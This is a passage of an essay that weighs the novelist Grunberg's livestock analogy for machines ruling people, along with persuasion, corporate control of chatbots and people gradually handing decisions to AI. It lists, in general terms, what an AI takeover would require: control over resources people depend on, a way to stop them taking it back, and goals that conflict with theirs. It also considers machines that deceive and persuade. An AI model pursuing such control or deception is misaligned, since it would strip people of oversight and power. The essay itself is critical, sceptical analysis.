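Grunberg's comparison with livestock shows what machines would need in order to rule people. People rule cows because they control the food, the fences and the breeding. Machines would need similar control over things that people depend on, and some way to stop people from taking it back. They would also need goals that conflict with ours, because a machine that could rule us but only ever did as we asked would still be a tool. A machine could write better novels than people without any of this, just as chess computers have been better than every grandmaster for years without gaining power over people.

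The best argument for a link between novels and power is probably that a machine able to write *Tirza* must understand human motives, and could use that understanding to persuade and deceive. This assumes that skill with invented characters carries over to real people, who have plans of their own and can walk away. Experiments in which a machine writes 450 words on request don't test that assumption, and a persuasive machine would still need a goal.

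The masters could also be human. Grunberg asked whether AI could ever break away from the way people had programmed it, or would always remain a tool in fallible hands, and he left the question open. If it remains a tool, whoever controls it has the power, and one of van Oostendorp's complaints about chatbots is that only large corporations control them.

People could also lose control to machines that have no goals, by handing over one decision after another because it is convenient. Grunberg's advice to scientists, not to offload our responsibilities onto AI, fits this danger better than his comparison with livestock does. He sometimes hands over decisions himself, to an object with neither goals nor creativity. He told Werkhoven that he carries a small die in his pocket and sometimes lets it decide for him, as a way out of an "unbearable responsibility".
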